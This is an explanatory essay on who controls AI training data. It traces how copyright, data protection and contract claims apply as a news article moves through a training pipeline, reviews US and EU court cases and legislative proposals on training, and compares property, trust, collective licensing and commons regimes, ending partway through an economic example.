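# Who controls AI training data? Property, trusts, collective licensing and commons, and what each means for alignment

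## What is training data in law, and what must a legal regime decide?

Training data is everything an AI model learns from. For large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that includes web pages, books, licensed archives, users' conversations, people's ratings of answers, and text written by other models. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, need a great deal of it. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, quotes a trade group's figure of "millions or billions of works". Most of the people who made those works did not make them for AI training, and lawmakers and courts have not settled who may permit, refuse, price or inspect this use.

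Training data is not a legal category. A corpus, the collection a developer assembles for training, mixes material that separate bodies of law already govern. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025), a report on EU law from the French research institute Inria, sorts this material into copyrighted works, personal data, trade secrets, public sector data and open data. One item can fall under several of these categories at once, and the report gives the example of a copyrighted article that contains personal information. The legal claims on such an article change as it moves through the training process, and some weaken without anyone having decided that they should.

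### One article, from the web to the model

Suppose a local newspaper publishes an online article that quotes a former hospital patient, by name, on her illness. Copyright gives the author, or the newspaper if the author has signed the rights over, the exclusive right to copy and distribute the article. In the EU, that right lasts until seventy years after the author's death. The patient would not normally own any part of the article, but EU data protection law, the GDPR, requires an organisation to have a legal ground for whatever it does with information about an identifiable person, and its rules are stricter for health information. She keeps that protection after the interview is public.

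Then a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches the article. The newspaper has two more defences here. Its terms of use may forbid scraping and AI training under contract law. It can also use technical controls, by listing the crawlers that should stay away in a file called robots.txt or setting its server to refuse them outright. Constantin and colleagues note that with both controls, a newspaper can name only the crawlers it has heard of, and may drop out of search results and AI-generated answers if it blocks too widely. EU copyright law adds an opt-out. It allows commercial text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the rightholder has stated by appropriate means that the work may not be used for training. Many publishers try to make this statement through robots.txt.

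But the developer may never visit the newspaper's site. Common Crawl, a free archive, holds over 250 billion pages gathered across 17 years, and the Copyright Office describes it as a particularly common source. A developer who takes the article from there has not agreed to the newspaper's terms or encountered its server settings. Contracts bind the people who enter them, so the terms are weak against someone who gets the article from a third party, and a block the newspaper puts up today does not remove copies made last year. Copyright and data protection law, by contrast, apply to whoever holds the article. The Office notes that when developers call such data "publicly available", they may mean only that it is on the internet.

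Raw web text is messy, so the developer curates it next. Automated filters remove duplicates, error messages and explicit material, but would probably keep an edited news article. Cleaning removes menus and "read more" links, and sometimes the author's name and copyright notice, but may leave the patient's name in the text. The developer then merges the result with other datasets and may up-sample the ones it values, so that they appear more often in training. All this involves further copying, which in the Office's view clearly engages the right of reproduction, even if the developer may have a defence under fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Each step also processes the patient's data again, which needs a legal ground. The article's provenance, the record of where it came from and on what terms, often starts to be lost during curation.

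The developer gains a new claim over the finished corpus. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not readily accessible, if it is valuable because it is secret, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The newspaper article, which anyone can read, meets none of these conditions, but the list of what the corpus contains, and in what proportions, can meet all of them. A separate database right, lasting fifteen years, may protect the investment in assembling the corpus. The newspaper and the patient keep their rights, but they cannot tell when to use them because outsiders cannot see what the corpus contains.

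In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from the corpus. Software turns the text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, to make the correct token slightly more likely. The model processes the article in a batch with others. By then the developer has copied the corpus to fast storage, and training creates more short-lived copies in memory.

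Whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data is disputed. Google told the Copyright Office that they do not, while publishers pointed to models that reproduce text almost word for word. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) explains that both sides can be partly right, because the patterns a model learns may be very abstract or so specific that they are the text itself. One study that the Office cites found that GPT-J, a small open model, had memorised at least one percent of a corpus of over 200 million documents. Duplicates make memorisation more likely, so a model is more likely to memorise a version of the hospital article that forty other sites reprinted than one that ran once. If the model has memorised the article, the Office sees a strong argument that copying the weights also copies the article, and the newspaper could then have a claim against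 a company that only downloaded the model. Otherwise the copyright claim covers the copies made in producing the model but not the weights.

The patient's position at this stage depends on which legal ground the developer can use. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", which requires no consent but requires them to weigh their interest against hers. Relying on it for AI has been contentious. EU governments agreed in October 2026 to write it into the GDPR for the development and operation of AI, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026), a German news report. They refused to narrow the definition of personal data, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, 2026), so the patient's quotation would remain protected. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. If the change passes,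 the patient would have to object to a use she has probably never heard of.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which shape a model's behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards. It uses less data, chosen more carefully, and the article can re-enter in several ways. A contractor might write an example summary of it, or another AI model might paraphrase it into practice questions. A user might also paste the whole text into a chatbot and ask for the main points. If the service trains on conversations, the article then becomes training data under terms of service that the user accepted but the newspaper and the patient never saw. Each route adds a contract between people who may have no right to license the article.

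*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) divides the process into eight stages and shows that a model's outputs can feed back into the datasets.

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call this process a supply chain because different organisations often carry out different stages. Apple trained one family of models on several data mixtures in sequence, and other companies have further trained the weights Meta released. "The developer" in the hospital example could easily be four organisations, each holding a different part of the record.

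### Nonrival, but possible to fence

Economists call a good nonrival when one person can use it without leaving less for others. Two farmers cannot plant different crops in the same square metre of soil, but a hundred developers can train on the hospital article and the newspaper still has it. Data is also partly excludable, because a paywall, login or contract can keep people out, though copies are easy to make and tend to get past these barriers. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) adds that data can become rival in practice. For instance, once the questions of a benchmark test leak into training corpora, the test no longer measures much. Crawlers also use up capacity on the servers they visit.

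Many firms can use the same data at once, which creates increasing returns to scale. Suppose output depends on capital, labour and data, Y = f(K, L, D). A second data centre with its own staff can use the same data as the first, so doubling only capital and labour doubles output, f(2K, 2L, D) = 2Y. If more data helps at all, then doubling all three inputs more than doubles output. The economists Jones and Tonetti, whose work Oderinwale and Kazlauskas summarise, found that these increasing returns set private incentives against social efficiency. Society gains when many firms use the same data, but a firm that holds the data may gain more by keeping it from rivals.

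The usual argument for owning land starts from scarcity, because somebody has to decide who plants and an owner has reason not to exhaust the soil. That argument mostly doesn't apply to data, which becomes scarce only when someone restricts access to it. Other arguments remain. Somebody has to pay reporters, and a chatbot's summary can take an article's readers even though it leaves the article itself untouched. A patient's concern about her medical history has little to do with scarcity, since a hundred uses of it are worse for her than one.

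Data is also awkward to sell, because a buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, and anyone who examines it can copy it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox, and it affects outside inspectors as much as buyers.

### Four regimes and three powers

A legal regime for training data has to replace or organise these overlapping claims. Schneider's *Digital Sovereignty and Governance in the Data Economy* distinguishes data as a private good under the market, a public good under the state, a common good under a community, and a trust under a trustee. That list omits collective licensing, which comes from copyright practice and is an obvious candidate when there are millions of works. The table compares collective licensing with property, trusts and commons, and includes the state mainly as the creator of compulsory licences.

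| Regime | Who decides | If nobody acts | Who is paid | Who may look inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property: an identified owner may refuse or sell each use | Each owner | No use, unless the law treats silence as permission | The owner, often a publisher or platform | Whoever the contract admits |
| Data trust: a trustee manages data, or rights over it, under a legal duty to beneficiaries | The trustee | Data outside the trust stays under existing law | Beneficiaries, if the trust charges | The trustee, and anyone it appoints |
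| Collective licensing: one body licenses many owners' works for one fee | The licensing body, or the legislature | Work stays out of a voluntary scheme, and falls into an extended or compulsory one | Rightholders, by a formula | The body, as far as it needs to divide the fee |
| Commons: the community that makes or uses the data governs it by its own rules | The community | The standing rules apply | Often nobody; the rules may require contributions | Members, and often the public |

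A levy is a payment set by law for a use that owners can no longer refuse, so it belongs in the same category as compulsory licensing. A commons has rules set by a community, which open access lacks.

Schneider treats her categories as ideal types, and real arrangements mix them. A share-alike licence, which lets anyone reuse a work if they share what they make from it on the same terms, supports a commons but depends on the author's copyright. The payment column also simplifies who gets paid. Of 24 major data deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the people who had created the data; the rest paid intermediaries. Under a property regime, the newspaper might receive a fee for the hospital article while the reporter received nothing, and the patient would have no part in the negotiation.

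We can compare the regimes by how they assign three powers. The power to train is the ability to build a model from the data, which requires legal permission and the money to obtain and use the data. The power to audit is the ability of someone other than the developer to inspect a model's training data or behaviour. The power to correct is the ability to remove or change what a model learned by retraining it, filtering its outputs, withdrawing it, or unlearning. Unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Existing law spreads these powers unevenly. Copyright may let the newspaper refuse training, but it does not let the newspaper inspect the corpus. The GDPR lets the patient ask for erasure in some cases, but she first has to find out who holds her words, and Constantin and colleagues even call unlearning impossible. The developer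 can usually inspect and change its own model without asking either of them.

These powers bear on alignment, the task of getting an AI system to act as its developers, its users and the public have good reason to want, because a model's behaviour comes largely from its data. A model gains much of its ability in pretraining, and post-training uses further data to bring its behaviour closer to human preferences. Some researchers hold that almost all of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, while others call that an oversimplification. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that the choices of the people who curate a dataset affect what users can later generate with the model. A legal regime that changes what goes into the corpus can therefore change how the model acts, an effect that experiments have begun to measure. A regime that keeps the corpus closed makes it harder for outsiders to trace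 bad behaviour to its source. Stronger rights to refuse do not necessarily help, because if careful publishers withdraw their edited text, developers may fall back on public domain works, which are often dated, and on whatever else is easy to obtain, some of it biased or abusive.

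## Do developers need permission to train today?

No US appeals court has decided whether a company may train a chatbot on copyrighted work without permission. In June 2025, two trial judges found the training in their cases lawful, but for conflicting reasons. One of the companies in those cases then agreed to pay $1.5 billion because of how it had obtained its books. EU law probably lets a developer copy works for training unless the rightholder has opted out, though the EU's highest court has not confirmed this reading.

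### The four fair use factors

In the US, a developer that copies a protected work without permission infringes copyright unless it has a defence. Most rely on fair use, and the developer has to prove it. Sookman (2025), in *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross*, lists the four factors that a court must weigh:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
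- the nature of the copied work
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the work's value or potential market

Judges weigh the factors together instead of tallying them, and may consider other things too. Purpose and market effect usually matter most. To assess purpose, courts ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it does something new with the work instead of substituting for it. The standard example is Google Books, for which Google scanned whole libraries without permission. In 2015 a federal appeals court found this fair because people used the result to search for books and could read only snippets. The Supreme Court tightened the test in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. A commercial use that shares the original's purpose now needs some further justification, even if it adds new meaning.

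The other two factors rarely decide a case. Novels get stronger protection than factual summaries. Copying a whole work normally counts against the user, but courts accept it when the purpose requires it, as with a search index.

This test is hard to apply to training because a judge must first choose which act to assess. A developer downloads a file, stores it, trains a model on it and then sells access to the model. The download may look like plain copying and the training like analysis, while the finished product may compete with the work used to train it. Much of the disagreement between the US rulings comes from this choice.

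### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, places headnotes above court opinions, which are short summaries by its editors of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to answer plain-language legal questions with passages from about ten million opinions, which have no copyright. Ross hired a contractor to write training examples so that its system could learn what a good answer looks like.

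The contractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross was therefore learning from the judgement of Westlaw's editors as well as their wording. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled. The trial judge compared each with the memo and the underlying opinion, and found that copying was beyond reasonable dispute for 2,243.

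That judge, Stephanos Bibas, had left most of the case for a jury in 2023. Before the trial he reviewed the material again and decided that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). In February 2025 he rejected fair use. Debevoise's *An early win for copyright owners in AI cases* (2025) reports that he found purpose and market effect favored Thomson Reuters, found the other two factors favored Ross, and held that market effect mattered more. Part of the harm he counted was to a market that Thomson Reuters had not entered, because he concluded that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025).

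The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the result in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court concluded that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a purpose highly similar to Westlaw's in order to compete directly with it.

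Ross's best argument that its purpose differed from Westlaw's was that it used the headnotes only in training and showed its users text from public opinions, whereas Westlaw shows the headnotes to lawyers. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the court accepted this as arguably a slight difference, then looked at what the training was for. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves but chose the headnotes because they were quicker to use, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying." Ross took only a small share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this did not help its case because each headnote is a complete work.

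The court found that the market harm factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw in the same market. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Those facts are enough to decide the factor without any theory about training licences. The court stated its holding in terms of direct competition and similar purpose, without mentioning licences, although some headlines presented the ruling as the end of fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging.

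The ruling is the first on AI training by a US appeals court, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters’ Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). However, Ross's system was not generative, meaning it did not write new text. The decision also binds only the federal courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the main chatbot cases are in California and New York. Still, copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested there almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that generative AI companies facing lawsuits have reason to worry. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that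 the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways.

How far the reasoning in *Ross* extends probably depends on the product. A chatbot that reports today's local news serves much the same purpose as a local newspaper. A coding assistant trained on novels doesn't serve the purpose of a novel, so *Ross* would be of little help to a novelist. The case also matters to developers who outsource their data work, because Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. Many of the examples used in post-training come from contractors.

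### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

The two rulings of June 2025 did concern generative models. Both came from the federal court in San Francisco, within two days of each other.

In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, mostly from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Judge William Alsup ruled separately on the training, the scanning and the pirated copies. He found the training highly transformative and therefore fair, and noted that the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. He found that scanning the purchased books was also fair, because it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But Anthropic had kept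 the pirated books in a permanent general library, including some it might never train on. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, and that a later transformative use did not excuse the piracy.

Judge Vince Chhabria faced similar facts in *Kadrey*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta over its Llama models, and Meta had also taken books from pirate libraries. Chhabria declined to judge the download separately from the training. He reasoned that Meta downloaded the books to train on them, so the download and the training had the same purpose. He left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated files to others, which was possible because the software it used can upload pieces of a file while downloading it.

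The judges differed more sharply on market harm. The authors in both cases worried that models would fill the market with cheap competing books. Under this theory, called market dilution, a novelist can lose a sale to a machine-written romance even if it copies nothing. Alsup gave this argument no weight. He compared it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more rival authors, and held that copyright does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

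Chhabria thought the comparison was wrong, because no schoolchild can produce countless books in the time it takes to write one. He expected dilution to decide many future cases against developers, and thought it would matter more for ordinary romance or spy novels than for books by writers whom readers seek out by name. But the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had barely argued the point and offered no meaningful evidence, so Meta won. Chhabria stressed that his ruling covered only these thirteen plaintiffs and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful.

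Dilution is an unusual theory because copyright does not normally protect style or genre. A human novelist who reads two hundred thrillers and writes another also adds to the competition, but owes the earlier authors nothing. Chhabria answers that courts assessing fair use look at the effects of copying, and here the copying gives the model its ability to compete. The theory therefore depends on how much the copied books contribute to that ability. Removing one author's thrillers would hardly change what a model can write, while removing all thrillers might change it a good deal, so the theory is easier to prove for a large class of authors than for one. No court has yet held a full trial on it. The US Copyright Office endorsed dilution in a report a month before *Kadrey*, but conceded that it was uncharted territory.

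### The Bartz settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. In July 2025 he let the authors sue on behalf of a class of rightholders. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top figure only for wilful infringement. For the roughly 482,000 works eventually listed in the settlement, damages would come to between about $360 million and $72 billion.

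Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work before lawyers' fees and costs. The list of covered works is much shorter than the seven million files because many files were duplicates and the class covered only books that had a standard identifier and whose owners had registered them with the Copyright Office in time. Authors who never registered their books get nothing from the settlement but keep any claims they had.

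Anthropic also had to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two pirate libraries, along with any copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them as evidence. It did not have to destroy or retrain any model. In exchange, the rightholders released their claims over the listed works, but only for conduct up to 25 August 2025. The release does not cover claims about what Claude produces, whatever the date. Anthropic received no licence for future training. The court gave preliminary approval in September 2025 and final approval in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

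Anthropic paid the $3,000 a book to end a case about piracy, after it had already won on training, so the figure is not a price for training on a book, though people often cite it as one. A developer that follows Alsup's ruling can buy a used copy for a few dollars, scan it and train on it, and the author receives nothing from that sale. The settlement doesn't bind anyone else, and other judges may follow or ignore Alsup's order because it is one trial judge's opinion.

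### In re OpenAI

The largest pending test is a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued both companies that December. A dozen similar cases were combined in April 2025. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). A judge can do this through summary judgment if the facts that matter are not in dispute.

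OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works without reproducing them. Microsoft's motion covers the books and news articles used to train the model behind its Copilot assistant (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The news organisations replied in October that the companies want to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, more than twenty times the number in the *Bartz* settlement.

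On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and groups outside the case. Record labels, actors' and writers' unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz support the plaintiffs. Library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the investment firm Khosla Ventures support the defendants. Authors' groups are on both sides, with the Writers Guilds backing the plaintiffs and Authors Alliance backing OpenAI. The classification of some briefs is contestable. OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs that it presented as favouring fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*), including one by the law professor Matthew Sag, whom Hendrix lists as supporting neither party.

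OpenAI's list also includes the US government. The Justice Department told Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The department's view carries some weight but does not bind a court. Ross cited it in its own appeal and lost. Thomson Reuters had argued in that case that the department's view gave Ross no support, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The government is also divided, since the Copyright Office's report was considerably more favorable to rightholders.

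The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two sides. It told Stein that training the models behind ChatGPT was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. News reports showed no ruling from Stein by early December 2026.

### The circularity objection

Suppose the local newspaper with the hospital article offers developers a training licence for $10,000 a year, and a developer trains without one. The newspaper has lost $10,000 only if the developer needed the licence, and the developer didn't need it if the training was fair use, which is what the court is trying to decide. A court that counts the unpaid fee as market harm is therefore assuming that the training wasn't fair use. An owner could then defeat a fair use defence just by offering a licence.

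Alsup and Chhabria accepted this objection. Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to a market in training licences. Chhabria held that lost fees cannot count where the use is transformative, because otherwise the owner would win on market effect in every case. Bibas, however, counted a potential market for training data. He had left the point open in 2023, then decided in 2025 that Ross had not shown enough evidence against such a market, as JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* explains. This approach gives defendants the difficult task of disproving a market that does not yet exist.

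The usual reply comes from older decisions by the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Stein. In 1994 it ruled against Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. A clearing house already sold licences for this, and the court counted the lost fees as harm, but only because the market was "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In 2006 it ruled for a publisher that had reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters at small size in an illustrated history of the band. It refused to count the lost fees in that case because a copyright owner cannot take over a transformative use by starting to sell licences for it.

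The two cases are consistent if the court first decides the purpose of the use, without considering licences. Lost licence fees then count against a use that merely replaces the original, but not against a transformative one. I see no remaining circularity in this approach, but market effect adds little to the analysis, because the finding about purpose already determines whether lost fees count.

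Licences also have some value as evidence. The Copyright Office argued that unlicensed training should have a weaker legal case where developers can readily buy licences, and a stronger one where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. Getty Images, the Copyright Clearance Center and several startups have offered licences since the first lawsuits, which suggests that a market is possible for at least some works. Licensing deals show less about the value of permission itself, because a developer that pays a publisher may want clean files, articles behind a paywall, the right to display extracts or an end to a lawsuit. Counting such deals against developers would also give them a reason not to sign any.

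Other harms do not depend on the licence. If 300 subscribers cancel because a chatbot summarises the newspaper's stories, the newspaper has lost them whether or not the law requires permission to train. Lost readers and diluted markets are therefore a safer argument for publishers than lost licence fees. Developers do not have to buy a licence just because licences exist, but the availability of licences can further weaken the case of a developer that has already lost the argument about the purpose of its use.

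### The European exception and its opt-out

EU law has a list of specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. The one that matters for commercial training is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, which permits copying for text and data mining. The directive defines mining as any automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information such as patterns and correlations. The developer must have lawful access to the work and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Rightsholders can opt out, but they must do so expressly and, for online material, in a machine-readable form. Research organisations have a separate exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of.

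The form of an opt-out can decide a case. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer whose picture was in an AI training dataset, although the photo agency's website prohibited automated downloading. The prohibition was in ordinary English, and the court was not persuaded that software in 2021 could have recognized it as an opt-out.

Whether the exception covers generative AI is disputed. Lawmakers wrote it before ChatGPT existed, and critics argue that extracting information from a text is different from building a system that generates competing texts. But the definition is broad, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 opt-outs. That duty would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training.

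### Whether the weights contain a copy

Even if the exception covers the copies made during training, it may not cover a copy that stays in the finished model. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs after ChatGPT produced their lyrics, largely word for word, in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the model's weights reproduced the lyrics, even though they took the form of probabilities. The court found that the mining exception covered preparing the corpus but not memorising lyrics, because storing a song in a model is not analysis. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs. This was a first-instance judgment, open to appeal.

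A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The photo agency Getty Images had sued its developer, Stability AI. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

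The judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich case involved a model that reproduced lyrics nearly intact, while the model in the London case, on the evidence, stored none of the photographs. This fits Cooper and Grimmelmann's point that memorisation varies from work to work. A rightholder who can extract her work from a model has a much better claim than one who can show only that the developer trained on it.

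### Like Company v. Google

The first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice came from Hungary. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google because its Gemini chatbot had answered users' questions with summaries of news articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice about both the chatbot's training and its answers. On 3 November 2026, one of the Court's Advocates General advised the judges on how to decide the case. The judges often follow such advice but do not have to.

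*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court not to answer the training questions, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Szpunar discusses them anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional. In his analysis, training involves acts of reproduction, so it needs an exception. He favours applying the mining exception, and finds no conflict with the normal exploitation of works and no unreasonable prejudice to rightholders. If the Court adopted this analysis, the opt-out would be European publishers' main protection against training.

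Szpunar was less favourable to Google on Gemini's answers than on its training. Gemini can search the web, fetch pages and write a reply from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. He considers this an online use of a press publication, and EU law gives press publishers a separate right over such uses. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the chatbot could breach that right by following an article's phrasing closely enough that readers can skip the original, or by scraping past a paywall. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Reuters, 2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for the company, which is fair for the part on answers but not for the part on training.

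Szpunar and the Wikimedia Foundation made a similar distinction under different laws, within a week of each other. If courts adopt it, publishers will have more bargaining power over new articles that chatbots retrieve than over old ones that models have already been trained on.

### What is settled and what is not

A California developer that wants to train on the hospital article can cite two favourable trial rulings, but neither binds the next judge. It can be fairly confident that buying and scanning a book is safer than downloading a pirated one. If it is building a rival news service, *Ross* is a reason to worry, even outside the Third Circuit. It is still unclear whether dilution counts as market harm, or whether a court of appeals will consider a general chatbot transformative.

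EU law gives developers a written exception but requires them to check for opt-outs. Developers do not yet know whether the Court of Justice will apply it to training, or how higher courts will treat text memorised in a model's weights. Stein's pending ruling will probably not settle the question in the US either, because the losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit.

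## What would it mean to own training data?

The developer decides what to train on where training is fair use or a European rightholder has not opted out. Lawmakers could give that decision to somebody else by making training data property. Proposals differ on who the owner should be. For the hospital article, a training right under copyright would belong to the newspaper, while a property right in personal data would belong to the patient. China's policy does not name an owner and divides control among those who hold, process and trade the data.

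### Three proposals

Training involves copying, so the US Congress could create a training right by removing the fair use defence. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would do this. *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, explains that copying or computationally processing a work without permission would not be fair use if the purpose is training, fine-tuning or inference (running the finished model). The newspaper could then set its own price for the hospital article. Copyright doesn't protect facts, though, so a developer could still pay someone to report the story afresh.

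A proposal called "data as labour" would instead pay the people whose activity produces data. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that treating this data as free gives users less reason to contribute and distributes the gains unequally. They expect the dominant buyers to resist, and look to competition, regulation and a "data labor movement" to counter them. Lanier and Weyl, two of the five authors, also hope these payments could give people income and a source of meaning if many traditional jobs disappear.

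Paying for work is different from letting the worker own the result. A furniture company pays its carpenters and keeps the chairs. Similarly, AI developers pay experts to write and grade examples for post-training. Mercor, which recruits these experts, has revenue of about $450 million a year, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The experts earn an hourly rate but get no control over the model. So developers already treat data as labour when they need something new, but mostly not when the data already exists or when people produce it as a by-product of using a free service.

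Under the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, anyone who exploited a person's covered data without "express, prior consent" would owe that person the largest of the actual damages, three times the profits from the use, or $1,000. The bill's text counts training a commercial generative AI system as exploitation. If a corpus contained the data of a million people who had not consented, the minimum owed would be $1 billion. Courts could also order the use to stop. A press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, describes the bill as also barring training on copyrighted works, so both the newspaper and the patient might have a claim.

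The bill has made little progress since Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in July 2025. The tracking site Modern Action lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action. Blackburn's text is still a discussion draft. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The White House also opposes a consent rule for now. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that in March the White House told Congress to do nothing that would affect the courts' decision on fair use, although it was open to a voluntary licensing system.

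People can have a right to refuse uses of their data without owning it, as the patient's rights under the GDPR show. American Action Forum's *Hearing on Data Ownership*, testimony to a US Senate committee, argues that people can have privacy rights without property in their data, and that such property would be economically inefficient. Ownership adds the power to sell the data, including at a low price or permanently.

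China's central authorities took a different approach in a December 2022 policy document, often called the "Data Twenty Measures". It separates a right to hold data, a right to process and use it, and a right to trade the products made from it. A hospital might hold a set of scans, an AI company might have the right to train on them, and a data broker might sell access to the cleaned and labelled version. None of them has to prove it owns the scans, which avoids a dispute that could delay every deal. The document did not itself create enforceable rights, so a company's legal position depends on other laws and on local registration schemes. The split also leaves companies free to keep data to themselves, as a hospital might if it feared a competitor would use its scans.

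### Would owners share data or hoard it?

The best-known economic argument for giving data to individuals concerns this hoarding. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, model an economy in which people generate data by using products, as drivers do when their cars record a journey. Each firm learns from its own customers' data and from whatever it can buy of other firms'. In the simple version of the model, the data a firm can learn from is

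D = αxY + (1 − α)x̃NY

Here Y is the data that each firm's customers generate, and N is the number of firms. Each firm uses a share x of its own data, and a share x̃ of every firm's data goes into a shared pool. The weight α measures how much a firm's own data matters relative to the pool, and Jones and Tonetti set it to one half. Because data is nonrival, the pool grows with the number of firms, but a firm's own data does not.

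They then compare four rules about who decides. The benchmark is an imaginary planner who wants the best outcome for consumers, counting both what they consume and the privacy they lose. These are the results from the 2019 working paper:

| Who decides | Own data a firm uses | Data that other firms get | Welfare, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
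| Firms own the data | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| The law bans sales | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

Suppose there are ten carmakers, and each one's customers generate 100 units of data. With the shares in the table and output held fixed, each carmaker could learn from about 270 units if consumers owned the data, 115 if firms owned it, and 50 under a ban.

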